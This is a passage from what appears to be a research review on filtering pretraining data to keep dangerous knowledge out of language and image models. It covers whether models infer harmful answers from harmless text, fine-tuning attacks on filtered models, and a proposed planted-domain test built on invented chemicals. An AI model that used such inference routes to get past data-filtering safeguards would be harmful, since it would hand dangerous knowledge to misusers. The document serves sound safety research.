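These results are consistent with MedSafetyWorld, where ordinary filtering left many harmful answers recoverable, because the two filters removed different things. MedSafetyWorld's ordinary filter deleted harmful sentences but kept the harmless ones that imply them. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* is more like filtering-plus, because it deleted nearly everything on the subject, harmless or not. Both of these broader filters worked.

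They may also share the drawback of removing useful knowledge. Users could no longer learn from the filtering-plus model which drugs are dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability, but they left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of harmless knowledge because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. Any harmless knowledge that the filter removed would probably be concentrated in those subjects.

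### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a more precise filter to try to remove medicine from FineWeb-Edu while keeping related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models small enough for the experiment can learn some medicine.

Rathi and Radford used a classifier to label each token as medical or not. They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters using two methods. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but is never trained to predict them. Removal also masks the loss, but replaces each medical token with a placeholder. They compared these models with others trained on text from which they had removed whole medical documents.

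One measure of the effect of filtering is how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. By this measure, for the largest models, removing whole documents made training about 30 times less efficient at teaching medicine, and removing tokens made it more than 7,000 times less efficient. Models trained with either filter scored close to chance on questions from two sets of medical exams. The token-filtered models' free responses were sometimes fluent but completely wrong.

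The difference between 30 and 7,000 matters for the claim about inference. When the filter removed only whole documents, a model could still learn medicine from sentences in documents on other subjects. Much of the medical ability that seemed to survive therefore probably came from text the filter had missed. Without the finer filter, a researcher could easily mistake this leakage for inference. GPT-2 is an earlier example of such leakage, since it trained on English documents but learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

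Filtering became more effective as models grew over the sizes tested, which suggests that the larger models did not infer much more medicine from the remaining text. But the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous skill from a few examples the filter missed. Their classifier detects medical knowledge, so it could also miss text that teaches a medical skill without mentioning medicine.

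Filtering also leaves a model with some knowledge that later training can build on. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) both filtered out medical text and actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. Their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did. The filtered model's advantage could come from leaked medical text, from related knowledge such as biology, or from both.

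All these methods need good labels. The method of Shilov and colleagues, which confines unwanted knowledge to part of the network, is less affected when some labels are missing, but someone still has to decide which subjects to label.

### Facts, procedures and behaviours

Filtering worked well against knowledge of weapons-related biology and medicine, but poorly against compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of their sources. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests require no precise knowledge, so in their view a model can pick them up from almost any text. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from Maini and colleagues, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than the unfiltered ones.

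This distinction fits most of the evidence, but facts also differ in whether they can be deduced from other text. Nobody could deduce the result of a particular virus experiment from a general biology textbook, so deleting reports of the experiment should be enough. Other facts follow from statements that a filter might keep. In MedSafetyWorld, "drug B leads to heart failure" determines the answer to the harmful question. Whether deletion is enough therefore depends on whether the remaining text determines the answer and whether the model can make the necessary inference. The studies on biology and medicine mostly did not test this, because they deleted the surrounding subject too.

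Procedures may be the hardest case. Harmless documents can describe each step of a dangerous procedure as a standard technique, leaving out only how to combine and order the steps. Writing out its reasoning could help a model put the steps together, as it can with two-step questions, because even the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use information once it was in their context. Multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can assemble a procedure, so there is least evidence about the kind of inference that could do the most harm.

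Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list much of this as unresolved in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They interpret the evidence as showing that filtering out an entire scientific or engineering field gives more durable protection than filtering out a narrow scientific topic or a simple tendency such as toxicity. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, though developers often disclose too little about their filters to explain why results differ. They consider it unclear whether filtering can work when harmful and useful skills overlap closely, as in attacking and defending computer systems.

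They also ask whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that has passed a filter, and if so, how much data this takes and how the answer changes with model size. Several of them worked on *Deep Ignorance*, which had strong results from filtering, yet they still regard the question as open.

### Unsafe images from safe ones

Image models provide some evidence that a model can combine safe material into something unsafe, though the result may not carry over to a medium as different as text. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on collections of up to eight million images with different shares of unsafe images. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to produce an unsafe image.

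Friedrich and colleagues found that when 9.6% of an image generator's training images were unsafe, 26.4% of the images it generated were unsafe. After a classifier removed every training image it considered unsafe, the rate was still 16.6%. Unsafe images that the classifier missed explain little of this, since the rate fell only to 13.6% when the training data was limited to images that four different classifiers all accepted. When the filtered training images were photographs and other real web images instead of AI-generated ones, the rate was 23.1%. Tripling the model's size made almost no difference. On harmless prompts, only about 1% of outputs were unsafe, whatever the training data.

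Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the generator composes unsafe scenes from parts it has seen in safe images. This is plausible, but composing a scene is easier than inferring a hidden fact. The prompt already describes the unsafe combination, so the model only has to draw it. The equivalent task for a text model would be to reword a dangerous recipe given in the prompt.

The training data was also not entirely filtered, because the generator relied on a separate, already trained model to interpret prompts. Replacing that model with one trained to ignore unsafe concepts lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%, so some of the unsafe ability may have come from outside the filtered images.

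The results support the idea that some kinds of harm are easier to filter than others. Nudity and sexual content in the outputs rose closely with the share of unsafe training images, whereas hate and self-harm had no significant relationship with that share. A model needs training images of nudity to draw it well, but a scene can be humiliating because of how ordinary elements are combined. Further training on images that all four classifiers accepted raised the fully filtered model's rate by 8.7 points, to 25.3%, possibly because it made the model better at drawing in general.

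### The planted-domain test

Researchers could settle the question for text by planting an invented subject in a real web corpus, removing the unsafe answers about it, and testing whether models can still infer them. They would know everything the corpus contained about the subject because all the names used in it would be new. The models would still learn language and general reasoning from natural text.

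Suppose the documents describe invented cleaning products. Some include the fact that veltrine turns into corvane in warm water. Others contain a warning that corvane and ostamide together give off a choking gas. The filter keeps both facts because people need them to use the products safely, but it deletes every sentence that explains how to make the gas from veltrine and ostamide. To answer a harmful question, the model has to reverse the warning and combine it with the other fact.

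Researchers could assign hundreds of such items at random to four groups within the same corpus:

| Group | The corpus contains | A correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, stated | The answer itself | The model can recall planted facts |
| Harmless, implied | Only facts that imply the answer | The model can make this kind of inference |
| Unsafe, implied | Only facts that imply the answer | Inference gets past the filter |
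| Unsafe, absent | The names, but no facts that imply the answer | Guessing, or a flaw in the test |

The main result would be the difference in accuracy between the last two groups. The harmless groups would help to distinguish safety from a general inability to make such inferences. A second set of models could train on the same corpus with one, ten or a hundred of the deleted sentences restored per item, to measure how much leakage is needed to match the accuracy that inference produces.

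The test items should include single facts to reverse, pairs of facts to join, and procedures whose steps appear in different documents. Researchers should ask the questions before any refusal training, so that refusals can't hide knowledge, and count only correct answers. They should also test each model with and without written reasoning. Willingness to comply would need a separate test after refusal training, since it is a behaviour, not a planted fact.

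The parts of this experiment already exist. *Hubble* makes random insertions into web text, and *Connecting the Dots* scatters clues across its training data. At small scale, the compute needed is manageable. By the usual estimate, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes roughly 700 hours on one modern data-centre chip, and training a model on the scale of *Deep Ignorance* takes about 16,000. Because every corpus contains all four groups, they can be compared within each model, and the remaining compute can go to more model sizes and repeated runs.

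Dangerous knowledge would probably be harder to infer in an invented subject than in a real one, because real dangerous knowledge has many connections to ordinary chemistry, biology and engineering. A negative result would therefore be less conclusive than a positive one. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving the invented products some real chemical properties, but they would then lose some control over what the model already knows.

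If no model answered the unsafe implied items more accurately than the absent ones, deleting explicit answers might be enough to prevent inferences of that kind. If accuracy on the implied items rose with model size, developers would have to remove more of the surrounding subject for each larger model, which would also remove more useful knowledge. If accuracy rose only when models reasoned in writing, a company could check that reasoning for the inference, but anyone running downloaded weights could skip the check.
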